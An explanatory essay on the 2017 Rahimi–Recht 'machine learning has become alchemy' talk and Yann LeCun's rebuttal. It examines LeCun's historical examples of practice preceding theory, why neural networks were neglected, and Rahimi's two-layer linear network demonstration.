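# Yann LeCun's Reply to the "Machine Learning Has Become Alchemy" Talk and the Debate That Followed

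## What Rahimi, LeCun and Recht said in December 2017

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which a program gets better at a task by fitting itself to data. In December 2017 two machine learning researchers, Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, used a prize talk to argue that the field had become alchemy, because its methods worked but the people using them often could not explain why. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, answered in a public post that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. Rahimi replied within hours, and LeCun raised one more objection. Rahimi and Recht published a clarification within the week.

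The talk took place at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS, renamed NeurIPS in 2018), already the leading meeting in the field. NIPS had started 31 years earlier in Denver with about a hundred invited researchers. *NIPS* (2017), by the AI news site Synced, puts attendance in Long Beach, California, at 8,000. Abel's *NIPS 2017 Notes* (2017) puts the previous year's at 5,000, so at least 3,000 of the people there had not attended the year before. The conference's opening slides (NIPS, 2017) announced a single test-of-time award, which honors a paper from ten years earlier that has had lasting value. A committee had chosen Rahimi and Recht's 2007 paper on random features.

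It helps to know what that paper did, because LeCun later took a swipe at it. A kernel machine is a learning method that labels a new example by its similarity to the training examples, and a function called the kernel, $k(x,y)$, scores how similar any two examples are. With a million training examples, the full table of scores has a trillion entries. Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, proposed a way round the table. Pass each example $x$ through a batch of randomly drawn functions (cosine waves with random frequencies, say) and call the list of results $z(x)$. If the functions come from the right distribution, then

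$$z(x)\cdot z(y)\approx k(x,y),$$

and a fast linear method working on the $z$'s does roughly what the kernel machine would have done. Training never touches the random functions. It only fits the weights of a linear combination of their outputs, and with the usual choices of error measure that makes the whole thing a convex method: the training problem has no local minima worse than the global one, so one can prove that training converges. Rahimi and Recht also supplied bounds on how good the approximation is.

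LeCun had spent his career on methods without such proofs. *The Network Effect*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that he developed convolutional neural networks at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s and remembered well the field's "time in the intellectual wilderness". A neural network consists of layers of simple units connected by adjustable weights, and deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. This training changes the features as well as their final combination, so the optimization problem is no longer convex.

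### The talk, 5 December

Rahimi spoke for the pair in a twenty-minute award talk at NIPS on the morning of Tuesday, 5 December. In the second half, he turned from the old paper to the state of the field. He recalled working in 2007, when the people he called the "NIPS rigor police" were reviewing papers. He then said that machine learning had become alchemy, the line people repeated afterwards.

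Alchemy here means a way of working that gives practical results without an understanding of why. Rahimi credited alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making, dyes and various medicines, and said machine learning had likewise produced programs that beat people at Go and recognize objects and voices. The uncomfortable part of the analogy is that a craft can succeed for centuries while most of what its practitioners believe about it is false. The alchemists thought they could turn base metals into gold, and according to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), the Scientific Revolution had to dismantle two thousand years of their theories before physics and chemistry could develop.

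According to a summary by the journalist Matthew Hutson, quoted in MindBlog's *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018), Rahimi thought that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others fail, and that they lack rigorous criteria for choosing one architecture (the layout of a network) over another. In the talk, Rahimi supported this with examples about gradient descent and batch normalization. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, adjusting its weights in small steps that reduce the error. Batch normalization, introduced in 2015, rescales the signals between layers and usually speeds up training.

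Synced quotes Rahimi as saying, "If you are building photo sharing systems, alchemy is OK." But he worried that the field had moved on to systems that govern health care, mediate civic debate and influence elections, and he wanted to live in a society where such systems rest on verifiable knowledge. On this view, how well a method needs to be understood depends on what people use it for. An unexplained failure is a nuisance in a photo app, but in a medical system it can hurt someone, and nobody will know how to prevent the next one.

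Rahimi proposed a modest remedy of "simple experiments" and "simple theorems". In a simple experiment, a researcher changes one thing in a small set-up and observes what happens. Simple theorems are results about cases simplified enough to allow a proof.

### LeCun's post, 6 December

LeCun replied on Facebook the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the talk entertaining and well delivered but said he fundamentally disagreed with its message, which he took to be that current practice is akin to alchemy. He wrote that the word was insulting, "But never mind that: It's wrong!"

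LeCun then restated the complaint as one about missing *theoretical* understanding, with "theoretical" in brackets. Much of the later confusion comes from this small change. He agreed that understanding is good and is the purpose of many people at NIPS, but said that inventing new methods, techniques and "yes, new tricks" is another important goal, which a field may pursue without apology.

People remember the post for LeCun's claim that, in the history of science and technology, engineering artifacts have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". He gave five cases: the lens and telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics, radio and data communication before information theory, and the computer before computer science. Whether these cases support him is a question for historians of technology, but he also offered a mechanism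 that deserves separate attention. He argued that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, and take up a complicated one only when an invention gives it practical importance. If this is right, one should expect a gap between practice and theory in a young and successful technology.

LeCun called the comparison with alchemy "dangerous" as well as "wrong". This part of his argument is more personal, since it concerns the years when neural networks were out of favor. He argued, roughly, that because a neural network's loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) is non-convex, gradient descent might settle on a poor solution, and nobody could guarantee otherwise. In practice the networks worked well in many situations, then as now, but the community dropped them for more than ten years and worked on methods with proofs instead. LeCun wrote that calling today's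 practice alchemy because theory lags behind it is "exactly this kind of attitude", and that it could do the same damage again.

LeCun's pointed list of what people had worked on in the meantime included "provable" convex methods, "glorified template matching methods" and, in brackets, "1957-style random feature methods". The template matching is probably a dig at kernel machines, which compare a new example with stored ones. 1957 is the year the Perceptron, a learning machine, was built at Cornell. LeCun's lecture slides *Deep Learning* describe it as a fixed feature extractor with a simple trainable classifier on top, and present this as the traditional design from which deep learning departed. Random features have the same two parts, but use random functions where the Perceptron had hand-crafted ones. LeCun was therefore telling Rahimi and Recht, who had won a prize for lasting work, that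 their work was in spirit sixty years old and part of the detour.

LeCun compared sticking to methods because one can do theory about them, while ignoring others that work better, to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. He said scolding engineers because there is no theory yet is like criticizing James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot or Helmholtz, who worked out the physics of heat and energy.

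LeCun ended by saying that Rahimi should "fix it" by working on the theory of deep learning instead of complaining that others don't. He also wanted Rahimi to stop suggesting that "the Good Old NIPS world" was better when it used only "theoretically correct" methods. LeCun himself sat on the scientific advisory board of IPAM, a mathematics institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, and had taken part in many workshops there and elsewhere that brought theorists and deep learning researchers together. Another was planned for February. IPAM (2018) reported that it drew more than 165 participants and that LeCun's two public lectures had audiences of over 500.

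### Rahimi's reply and LeCun's rejoinder

Rahimi replied six hours later, according to Synced, and conceded a lot. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he said that a colleague, Moritz Hardt, had told him exactly the same thing, "fix it", a year earlier. He had found it hard to make progress with a small group, and the scale of the task overwhelmed him. He described the talk as "a plea for others to help".

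He then rejected the word that LeCun had put in brackets. He wrote that the problem was one of pedagogy, not theory, and that "Math for math's sake won't help." He said LeCun builds good deep models because he has run more experiments than almost anyone. Newcomers lack that experience, and they find that researchers talk about whole models and hardly ever about small building blocks whose behaviour one could learn separately. (NIPS had many newcomers, since attendance had grown from 5,000 to 8,000 in a year.) Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches are important because they speed everyone up and fix immediate problems. He wanted the people who are good at them to hand on "pedagogical nuggets", by which he again meant simple experiments and simple theorems.

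Rahimi's reply was conciliatory, but it also changed the subject somewhat. In his talk he had asked for verifiable knowledge beneath systems that affect patients and voters, while in the reply he asked for help in becoming as productive as LeCun. The two requests overlap, since a clean experiment both teaches researchers and tests explanations. But a rule of thumb might satisfy only the second, because it may be easy to teach and make a newcomer faster yet still rest on a false explanation, as many alchemical recipes did.

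LeCun accepted the point about pedagogy but argued against the one about theorems. In a reply quoted in Synced's article on the exchange, published about 12 December, he said that simple and general theorems are good, but that neural networks may never have simple theorems of their own, for the same reason that physicists have no "analytical solutions of Navier-Stokes" or of the three-body problem. The Navier-Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and the three-body problem is to work out how three masses move under one another's gravity. In both cases physicists can write the governing equations in a few lines but have no general formula for what happens next.

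The warning is fair, and it was probably the most substantive new point anyone made after the talk. But it addresses only half of Rahimi's request, because researchers can run simple experiments even without a formula. The comparison with fluids even helps Rahimi a little, because people who study fluids have equations they trust and can test a hypothesis about a flow by controlled measurement, and he would have been pleased with a science of neural networks like that.

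### The addendum, 11 December

Rahimi and Recht published *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) on Recht's blog six days after the talk. Some of it corrects technical details in the examples about gradient descent and restores a sentence of praise for batch normalization that Rahimi had left out on stage. The rest discusses the talk's wording, explaining that they had hoped to give people a few phrases to use with collaborators, bosses, funding agencies and students, but several had been misunderstood.

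"Rigor" was the main one. They wrote that the most important part of rigor is "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They complained that empiricism in machine learning had come to mean trying things until something works or beating benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare their scores. They wanted controlled experiments that explain a puzzling phenomenon, as in experimental physics, with "because it worked" as a justification of last resort.

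Rahimi and Recht also denied that they wanted to slow anyone down. They asked for more effort in justification and no less invention. This answers LeCun's second point, since they agreed with him that invention is a goal alongside understanding.

The other two clarifications are harder to take at face value. Rahimi and Recht wrote that "alchemy" was not a pejorative and only named a methodology that produces practical results. But all successful engineering does that. Their definition omits the more hurtful part of the talk's meaning, that nobody knows why the methods work. On stage, Rahimi had also contrasted alchemy with the knowledge on which he would like society to rest. He and Recht may have meant no insult, but it is easy to see why someone whose life's work had just been called alchemy would hear one.

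In their addendum, Rahimi and Recht conceded that the term "rigor police" had backfired. They explained that it was a metaphor for an inner voice that holds one's own arguments to a higher standard. They had named four colleagues (Nati, Shai, Ofer and Manfred) because they often judged an argument by whether they would dare to present it to one of the four. They said they did not want to deputize a band of "vigilante theorists".

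### How much of the post answered the talk

LeCun and Rahimi agreed that the field did not understand its methods well enough, and LeCun said so explicitly in his post. They disagreed about what follows from this, and some of LeCun's points on that question fit what Rahimi had said much better than others.

LeCun's "Fix it" fits what Rahimi had said, because Rahimi had described a failing of the field and it was reasonable to ask what he was doing about it. Rahimi took the question that way himself. Recht already had an answer, since the conference schedule for the day of LeCun's post lists him as a co-author of a talk on the marginal value of adaptive gradient methods, a popular family of training algorithms. LeCun's remark about the good old NIPS world also fits, as a reply to the line about the rigor police.

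LeCun's claim that artifacts come before theory does not contradict the talk, even if he is right about all five of his examples. Rahimi had not said that theory must come first, and in his own analogy metallurgy and glass came long before chemistry. The claim does challenge the suggestion of decline. Rahimi had said that machine learning *has become* alchemy, and the addendum describes a growing gap between success and understanding. If practice normally runs ahead of theory, a gap alone is poor evidence that a field has gone wrong. Researchers might still have been able to close this gap faster than they were trying to, which is what the talk asked them to do.

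Rahimi had not asked the field to give up whatever it cannot prove. LeCun's charge of danger, his street light analogy and his attack on "provable" convex methods are good replies to that demand, but they do not answer Rahimi. In the addendum, he and Recht pointed out that the word "experiments" occurs at several central places in the talk, while "theorem" and "theory" barely appear. This was more than hindsight, since others had read the talk in a similar way before the addendum came out. Abel, then at Brown University, wrote up his notes the day after the conference closed and took the talk as a call for rigor, not necessarily for theory. Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher, had commented on 7 December in *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) that dismissing new ideas for lack of theory was "not what Ali suggested". Both could already have seen Rahimi's reply to LeCun, so their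 readings are not fully independent, but they match the remedy Rahimi had proposed on stage.

The talk's argument from health care and civic debate, the part that mattered most to people outside the field, dropped out of the exchange within a day. LeCun's post does not address it, and Rahimi did not return to it in his reply. In the addendum, he and Recht mention work on ethics, fairness, interpretability and safety only near the end, as complementary and equally important.

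LeCun had some grounds for his misreading, however. Synced quotes Rahimi as saying of the rigor police, "I miss them and I wish for them to come back." That wish fits actual people better than an inner voice, and the police in Rahimi's story were reviewers who could keep a paper out of the conference in 2007. LeCun remembered reviewers of that period as part of the community that had shut neural networks out. Now Rahimi was wishing for their return while accepting a prize for a convex method with convergence bounds, in front of an audience full of people who trained neural networks for a living. Synced's reporter also heard a demand for theory, and summed up Rahimi's worry as a lack of "theoretical understanding or technical interpretability".

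## LeCun's evidence from the history of technology

Others have argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them. Lemire's *Theory lags practice* (2015) made this argument almost three years before LeCun's post and also used James Watt as an example. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) took LeCun's side and added the example of ships, which people sailed for millennia before anyone wrote down the Navier-Stokes equations. The claim is hard to test with examples like these, because most inventions draw on several bodies of theory, and someone who wants to show that theory came late can usually pick one that did.

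### The five inventions

The lens is older than any good theory of it. Aristophanes mentions a burning glass in a comedy of 423 BC. The telescope is another matter, because optics was an old subject by the time Dutch spectacle makers put two lenses in a tube in 1608. Ibn al-Haytham had written his *Book of Optics* in Cairo around the 1010s, and European scholars had read it in Latin since about 1200. In 1604 Johannes Kepler explained how the eye focuses an image on the retina and why spectacles help. Nobody in Europe had yet published the exact law by which light bends as it enters glass,

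$$n_1\sin\theta_1=n_2\sin\theta_2,$$

where the $n$'s measure how strongly each material slows light and the $\theta$'s are the angles of the ray. Willebrord Snell found it in 1621 and Descartes published it in 1637. But Kepler managed without it. He used an approximation that holds for small angles, published a theory of the telescope in 1611, and proposed a new design with two convex lenses.

LeCun has described this gap as much longer. According to Harvard Magazine, he said in September 2019 that Galileo used the telescope long before scientists understood optics. In his Turing Award lecture, transcribed as *Yan Le Cun Turing Award Lecture 2019*, he said the delay was "at least 50 years". But Galileo began observing in 1609, two years before Kepler's book. Fifty years is about right only for the theory of color, which Newton published in 1672.

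Steam is LeCun's best case. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot did not publish his analysis of heat engines until 1824. In modern terms, Carnot's result is that an engine taking in heat at absolute temperature $T_h$ and giving it off at $T_c$ can turn at most a fraction

$$1-\frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

of that heat into work. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C, the limit is about 19%. Engineers had improved the engine for over a century without knowing that there was a limit. Even Carnot thought of heat as an indestructible fluid, which is false, and Clausius and Kelvin only sorted this out around 1850.

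Newcomen's engine ran on air pressure, which physicists already understood. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Torricelli had made the first barometer in 1643, and in the 1650s Otto von Guericke had shown that teams of horses struggled to separate two hemispheres once he had pumped the air out. In 1690 Denis Papin, who had worked with Robert Boyle, built a small cylinder in which condensing steam moved a piston. Historians disagree about how much of this work Newcomen, an ironmonger, had heard of.

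The theory of flight was developed at about the same time as the airplane. The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903. Martin Kutta, prompted by Otto Lilienthal's gliders, had published a calculation of lift in 1902. Nikolai Joukowski gave the general theorem in 1906, which states that lift per unit length of wing is $\rho V\Gamma$, where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $V$ its speed and $\Gamma$ the circulation of air around the wing. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl explained the thin layer of slowed air next to a surface, and by 1918 he had a usable theory of whole wings. The Wrights used none of this work, so LeCun is right that they did not need it.

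The Wrights did need measurements. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than the published figures had led them to expect, so they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wing shapes. They also found that a coefficient in use since the eighteenth century was about 50% too high. These were simple experiments in Rahimi's sense. In his Turing lecture, LeCun told a story with the same moral about Clément Ader, a French steam-engine designer who built a bat-shaped airplane. It took off 13 years before the Wrights flew, covered about 50 meters and crashed because nobody could control it. LeCun complained that Ader had copied the bat without trying a model, a glider, a kite or a wind tunnel. LeCun (2016) had been blunter in slides for his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, where he wrote that copying biology without understanding its principles is "doomed to failure". He said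 aerodynamics had shown engineers that airplanes don't need feathers.

For radio, the order depends entirely on which theory one picks. James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electromagnetic waves in 1865, Heinrich Hertz produced the waves in 1887 to test it, and Guglielmo Marconi started sending messages with them in 1895. Without the theory, Hertz would have had no reason to look. LeCun's post pairs radio with *information* theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, and that did come half a century after Marconi. Shannon proved that a channel of bandwidth $B$ with a signal-to-noise ratio $S/N$ can carry at most

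$$C=B\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

bits per second without error. Like Carnot's result, this is a limit on machines that people had already built.

The computer is the weakest of the five examples, because the central idea of computer science is older than the first electronic computers. In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other computing machine when given a description of it, and proved that there are problems no such machine can solve. In 1937 Shannon showed how to design switching circuits with Boolean algebra, which was then more than 80 years old. Konrad Zuse finished his programmable Z3 in 1941, and the American ENIAC ran in 1945. Much of computer science did come later, including the theory of which problems take too long to solve, developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

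LeCun's claim that inventions "almost always" come before the theory that explains them is too strong even for his own examples. The steam engine clearly came before its theory, and the telescope did by a few years. For flight, neither clearly came first, and for radio and the computer, some of the most important theory came before the invention.

### How LeCun restated the claim

LeCun kept using these examples, but he worded them more carefully. On the closing slide of a lecture in August 2018, he wrote that technology drives science "and vice versa". He discussed the subject most fully in *The Epistemology of Deep Learning*, a lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton on 22 February 2019, which included the heading "Theory often Follows Invention". In the lecture's abstract, he wrote that aerodynamics "largely followed" the airplane and that computer science followed the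 programmable calculator, whereas his post had said the computer. In his Turing lecture, he described the pattern as "not universal but it's pretty frequent", and the dates support this.

He also became more favorable to theory. The abstract calls empiricism a legitimate method of investigation, "albeit an inefficient one", and adds that theory, even if only conceptual, would greatly speed up progress. This resembles Rahimi's plea for shared understanding. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That's Not a Bad Thing*, LeCun nevertheless opened the lecture by saying that Rahimi had confused alchemy with engineering science, by which he meant inventing new artifacts by any useful means, including intuition, tinkering and luck.

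LeCun wanted an equivalent of thermodynamics for learning and intelligence. He had said the same to an audience in Eindhoven in November 2018, as Innovation Origins' *Facebook's head of AI delivers Holst Memorial Lecture* (2018) reported. The comparison suggests that such a theory would give engineers only partial guidance. An engineer can use Carnot's limit to work out how far an engine is from perfect and that hotter steam would help, but not how to build a boiler that can stand the pressure. In the Princeton abstract, LeCun warned that general theories have limited practical implications. In the 2018 slides, he left open whether the brain is just "a large collection of 'hacks'", in which case there may be no such theory to find.

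### Gilbert's objection

The argument resumed in 2023, when the machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert told VentureBeat that AI was a form of alchemy. LeCun posted that it was funny how people who "think theory has some magical properties" dismiss real engineering and empirical science, and linked to the Princeton lecture. Gilbert answered that the historical comparison fails because engineering of that type "was built atop natural science", so people understood the underlying mechanisms. He said an engineer can dam a stream or a river because theory captures the basic dynamics at any size, and that the same is true of telescopes. Large language models, in his view, are bigger than anyone knows how to investigate scientifically.

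Gilbert is right about the computer and almost entirely right about radio. The exception is Marconi's 1901 signal across the Atlantic, which he sent when many physicists expected the waves to continue straight into space. Nobody yet knew that a layer of the upper atmosphere reflects them, which Arthur Kennelly and Oliver Heaviside proposed the following year. Gilbert is half right about steam, since Newcomen's contemporaries understood air pressure but not heat. The Wrights' contemporaries had the equations of fluid motion but could not yet use them to work out much about wings.

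The telescope is a bad example for LeCun. Its inventors had no theory of it, and bigger, stronger telescopes showed colored fringes around stars because a simple lens bends different colors by different amounts. Astronomers found that longer telescopes reduced the problem, and Johannes Hevelius built one about 46 meters long, too early to use Newton's explanation of the fringes. People also built dams thousands of years before they had a theory of them. One of the oldest known, Sadd el-Kafara in Egypt, probably washed away before its builders finished it.

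Gilbert's objection now holds only as a difference of degree. In most of the five cases, the inventors could use some established science to decide which quantities to measure. The programmer of a neural network knows every arithmetic step it performs but not which larger quantities matter, much as someone could know the equations for each drop of water in a river without knowing what to measure in the river as a whole.

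### Why researchers dropped neural networks

LeCun's other historical argument is about his own field. He blames the long neglect of neural networks on a taste for proofs. Neural networks did fall out of favor. In March 2009, LeCun (2009) still described the kernel machine as the most common architecture in machine learning. He later told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, on the podcast *Machine Learning*, that neural networks had become a "topic of mockery", which was one reason he and his colleagues rebranded them as deep learning. When NIPS rejected their proposed workshop in 2007, they held a "pirate" one, and hundreds of people came.

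The evidence about why researchers abandoned neural networks is more mixed. LeCun told Mitchell that people stopped working on them because the theory was unsatisfactory, and moved to methods where it was easier. Mitchell's memory that speakers in the 1990s were careful to call their Bayesian methods "principled" supports this. LeCun's most vivid story of rejection supports it less well, because he mentions no complaint about missing convergence proofs. In 2011 he and his colleagues sent a leading computer vision conference a paper on a network that labeled every pixel of an image. It matched the best results and ran fifty times faster than its nearest rival, but all three reviews were very negative. As LeCun tells it, the reviewers mostly did not believe that a method they had never heard of could work so well, and one objection was that there was no need to learn features that could be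 built in by hand.

In the Turing lecture, LeCun gave other reasons why the community had abandoned neural networks. He said that it lacked large data sets, that the software was hard to write, and that computers were too slow for most applications. He did not list theory. The data set that Bell Labs gave him in 1988, which he remembered as huge, had about 7,000 handwritten digits. The network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, and convinced the field, trained on 1.2 million images. According to Harvard Magazine, its main author, Alex Krizhevsky, used a specialized chip that cut the training from months or years to less than a week. *Neurons spike back*, a history of the field's revival by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, also stresses massive data and the growth of computing power.

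The rival methods were also good. Support vector machines are kernel machines that separate two classes by the widest possible margin, and their training problem is convex. They came out of the same Bell Labs group as LeCun's networks. Guyon, one of their inventors, traces them in *Data Mining History* (2016) to a 1989 comparison of neural networks with kernel methods, so experiment had a part in their origin as well as proof. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) compared the methods on a test of 10,000 handwritten digits. The best convolutional network got 0.7% wrong and the best support vector machine 0.8%, a difference of ten digits, so choosing the method with the tidier mathematics meant losing very little accuracy on this test. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard,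 Steinkraus and Platt reduced a network's error rate to 0.4%. They called the variety of neural network methods in use a "confusing plethora" and said that the most important practice was to get as large a training set as possible.

LeCun stopped working on neural networks from about 1996 to 2001. He told Mitchell that the community had already lost interest by then, and that AT&T had split up, which separated his group from the engineers who turned its check readers into products. A different company got the patents on convolutional networks. He was depressed about it for a while and worked on image compression.

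His post also says that neural networks worked in practice then "just as they do now", which exaggerates. Networks with few layers did work well in the 1990s, but researchers didn't yet know everything they needed to train deep ones. For years LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought that a deep network first had to be trained without labels. According to LeCun, they later found that this was unnecessary if they used a different function inside the units, normalized the signals properly and applied a few other tricks.

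In their own account of this period, Rahimi and Recht said that they started the random features work to curb the hype about deep learning, and then found no reproducible deep learning results to compare with. Their initial skepticism gives LeCun some support, but the lack of reproducible results weakens his claim of "ample empirical evidence", because evidence is unlikely to persuade outsiders who can't reproduce it.

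A taste for proofs was probably one of several reasons researchers dismissed neural networks. The field changed its mind quickly after the ImageNet result. LeCun says that the vision conference rejected papers with neural networks in 2012 and papers without them by 2014. Nobody had found a convergence proof in the meantime, which suggests that researchers had mostly been waiting for decisive results, which needed data and fast chips. LeCun could fairly reply that the results would have come sooner if more people had been trying. In his 2023 post he called blind trust in irrelevant theory "a major reason" for the dismissal of neural networks between 1995 and 2010, which is easier to defend than his 2017 account, which gave a single cause.

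The history of the telescope includes a better precedent for LeCun's argument than any he used. Newton concluded from his theory of color that no lens telescope could be free of colored fringes. He was wrong, but his authority discouraged people from trying to make one. Chester Moor Hall made a nearly fringe-free lens around 1733 by combining two kinds of glass, and John Dollond patented one in 1758.

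### The street light

LeCun took his comparison with lost car keys from an old joke about a man who searches under a street light because he can see better there. In his comparison, the lit area stands for convex methods.

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, replied on 12 February 2018 in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory. He first agreed that in one sense LeCun was "very right". He quoted Jack Edmonds, who defined a standard notion of an efficient algorithm and warned in the same paper against letting any rigid criterion hold back practical algorithms that don't meet it. But Barak thought the streetlight joke assumes that the goal is to find the keys, which means looking where they fell. Someone who wants to understand the terrain does well to start with the part that is easiest to see, and then "shine new lights" further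 out.

This seems right, and it fits Rahimi's request for simple theorems and simple experiments. But it depends on the poorly understood methods resembling the well understood ones, which nobody can know in advance. Random features, for example, amount to a network with one hidden layer and fixed features, which puts them at the limit of what is well understood. Results about them might carry over to deep networks, or might leave out what LeCun thinks makes deep networks good, which is that they learn their features.

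A commenter on Barak's post argued that the joke also applies to practitioners, who search where the light is good because they concentrate on getting existing technology to work. Other researchers had found that tiny changes to a neural network's input could make the network fail dramatically.

### What the precedents can support

The history shows that building things before understanding them is normal and is not a sign of a failing field. To that extent, LeCun answered the insult he heard in the word "alchemy".

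LeCun's examples are much weaker evidence about whether or when a theory will appear. He chose inventions that succeeded and later got their theory, leaving out failures such as astrology and the search for a way to make gold, which also had centuries of skilled practitioners. The Quanta column, though favorable to LeCun, describes alchemy as a "hyper-science" that overpromised and underdelivered. Among the successes, the wait for a theory ranged from about three years for the telescope to more than a century for steam. Surgeons have used general anesthetics since 1846, but there is still no complete account of how they work.

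The precedents also don't show that it is safe to wait for a theory. Steam boilers killed many people in the decades before thermodynamics, especially on American riverboats. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, partly with government money, ran experiments to find out why. Its committee heated boilers under controlled conditions, some until they burst, and rejected a popular theory that the water was breaking down into explosive gas. They did this without a finished theory of heat. Cryptography is a less reassuring precedent. When Barak teaches it, he compares the field before Shannon and the public-key methods of the 1970s to alchemy, and for centuries people trusted their secrets to ciphers that others could already break.

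A long record of good performance helps, but interpreting it requires some understanding of who or what produced it. Bottou (2023), who built some of the early networks with LeCun, made this point in a seminar at the Collège de France with the example of a robot taxi. We can learn a lot from a human driver's record because we already know a lot about humans. If the record shows that the driver drinks too much beer, we know what that means, but we don't have the same background knowledge for interpreting a robot's record.

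## The evidence from experiments on neural networks

Rahimi's own evidence came from very small neural networks. In the talk's main demonstration, gradient descent failed to find a network's best weights, even though they are easy to work out in advance.

### The two-layer linear network

The network takes an input $x$, multiplies it by a matrix $W_2$ and multiplies the result by a matrix $W_1$. Its task is to imitate a fixed matrix $A$. If the inputs are random vectors that vary equally in every direction, the average squared error is

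$$\mathbb{E}\,\|W_1W_2x-Ax\|^2=\|W_1W_2-A\|_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $W_1W_2$ and those of $A$. Weights with zero error exist. Rahimi made the problem hard by giving $A$ a condition number of $10^{20}$. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and the condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest.

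A colleague thought $10^{20}$ was high. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht answered that $10^5$ gives similar behavior, and they published the code as a notebook, *Gradient Descent Doesn't Find a Local Minimum in a Two Layer Linear Net*. The network has 6 inputs and 10 outputs, and it was trained on 1,000 examples. They tried plain gradient descent and Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step for each weight, with four step sizes each. After 3,000 steps the error had fallen by a few orders of magnitude but not to zero. The curves look similar when one minimizes the exact average error, so more data would not help.

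The Levenberg-Marquardt method, a classical technique for least-squares problems, did not stall. It uses the fact that for small changes $\delta W_1$ and $\delta W_2$,

$$(W_1+\delta W_1)(W_2+\delta W_2)\approx W_1W_2+\delta W_1\,W_2+W_1\,\delta W_2.$$

The right-hand side is linear in the changes, so at each step the computer can solve directly for the pair that reduces the error most.

The following calculation is in neither the talk nor the notebook, but it shows why gradient descent can be so slow here. Shrink each matrix to a single number, so that $A$ becomes one singular value $s$ and the network's product becomes $a=w_1w_2$. Take the error to be $\tfrac12(s-a)^2$, start with the two weights equal, and make the steps so small that training is a continuous flow in time. Each weight then changes at a rate of $(s-a)$ times the other weight, which gives

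$$\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a).$$

Near the solution, the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every $1/(2s)$ units of time, which is 0.5 units for $s=1$ and 50,000 for $s=0.00001$. Gradient descent cannot compensate by taking larger steps, because steps above about 1 make the weight for $s=1$ unstable. A network with both singular values would therefore need more than 50,000 steps, and after 3,000 it would appear to have stalled permanently. The second layer causes this difference in speed, since with only one layer the equation is $da/dt=s-a$ and both values take the same time.

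So gradient descent is slow in this small case, but it doesn't get stuck. *Gradient descent with identity initialization* (2018) proves a similar result for deeper linear networks. If $A$ is symmetric and positive definite, and every layer starts as the identity matrix (which leaves its input unchanged), the number of updates needed to converge grows only polynomially with the depth and the condition number. But if $A$ is symmetric and reverses some direction, gradient descent from that start never converges, which is a more serious failure than slowness. Both results are simple theorems of the kind Rahimi wanted.

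Leaving the small singular value $s$ unlearned adds only $s^2/2$, or $5\times10^{-11}$, to the error, compared with 0.5 for the large one. A network that stalled before learning it would still predict almost perfectly, which favors LeCun's view that gradient descent works well enough in practice. The failure would matter to someone who needed the inverse of $A$, which magnifies the directions that $A$ shrinks, or who later used the network on inputs that were very large in the unlearned direction.

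The published code also has problems that leave the demonstration rather loosely controlled, even though it was part of a plea for controlled experiments. The code makes $A$ by multiplying ten rows of random numbers by evenly spaced factors, running from 1 to the intended condition number. Nine of the ten rows therefore end up within a factor of about nine of one another, which is enough to keep all six singular values well away from zero. On a plain reading, the true condition number is probably in the tens. If the version in the talk used the same line, $10^{20}$ and $10^5$ gave nearly the same matrix on different scales, and the addendum's check showed very little. The code also scores Levenberg-Marquardt by squaring the sum of the errors instead of summing their squares, so errors of opposite sign can cancel and its curve is not comparable with the others. Levenberg-Marquardt should still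 win on a problem like this.

Rahimi had also shown three cases in which a trivial change to the arithmetic seemed to upset training. The addendum withdraws one of them as a software bug. Adam keeps a running average of each squared gradient,

$$v\leftarrow\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)g^2,$$

and divides by its square root. The usual setting is $\beta_2=0.999$, but a change in the rounding procedure had turned this into 1. The average then ignores every new gradient and stays at its starting value of zero, so Adam divides by zero. In the other two cases, from the issues page of the software library TensorFlow, a change in the order in which the computer added up numbers led gradient descent to dramatically different solutions. These count for Rahimi as evidence that training is hard to predict. They count for less against the usefulness of the results, since different solutions can perform equally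 well.

### Faster training and worse results

In the addendum, Rahimi and Recht argued that practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent or Adam can fit it, so the designs that remain in use are those that suit these methods. A better optimizer may then reach a low training error sooner but produce a network with a higher test error, the error on new examples. The two concluded that gradient descent has no special learning properties and that the models "are simply selected to work well" with it.

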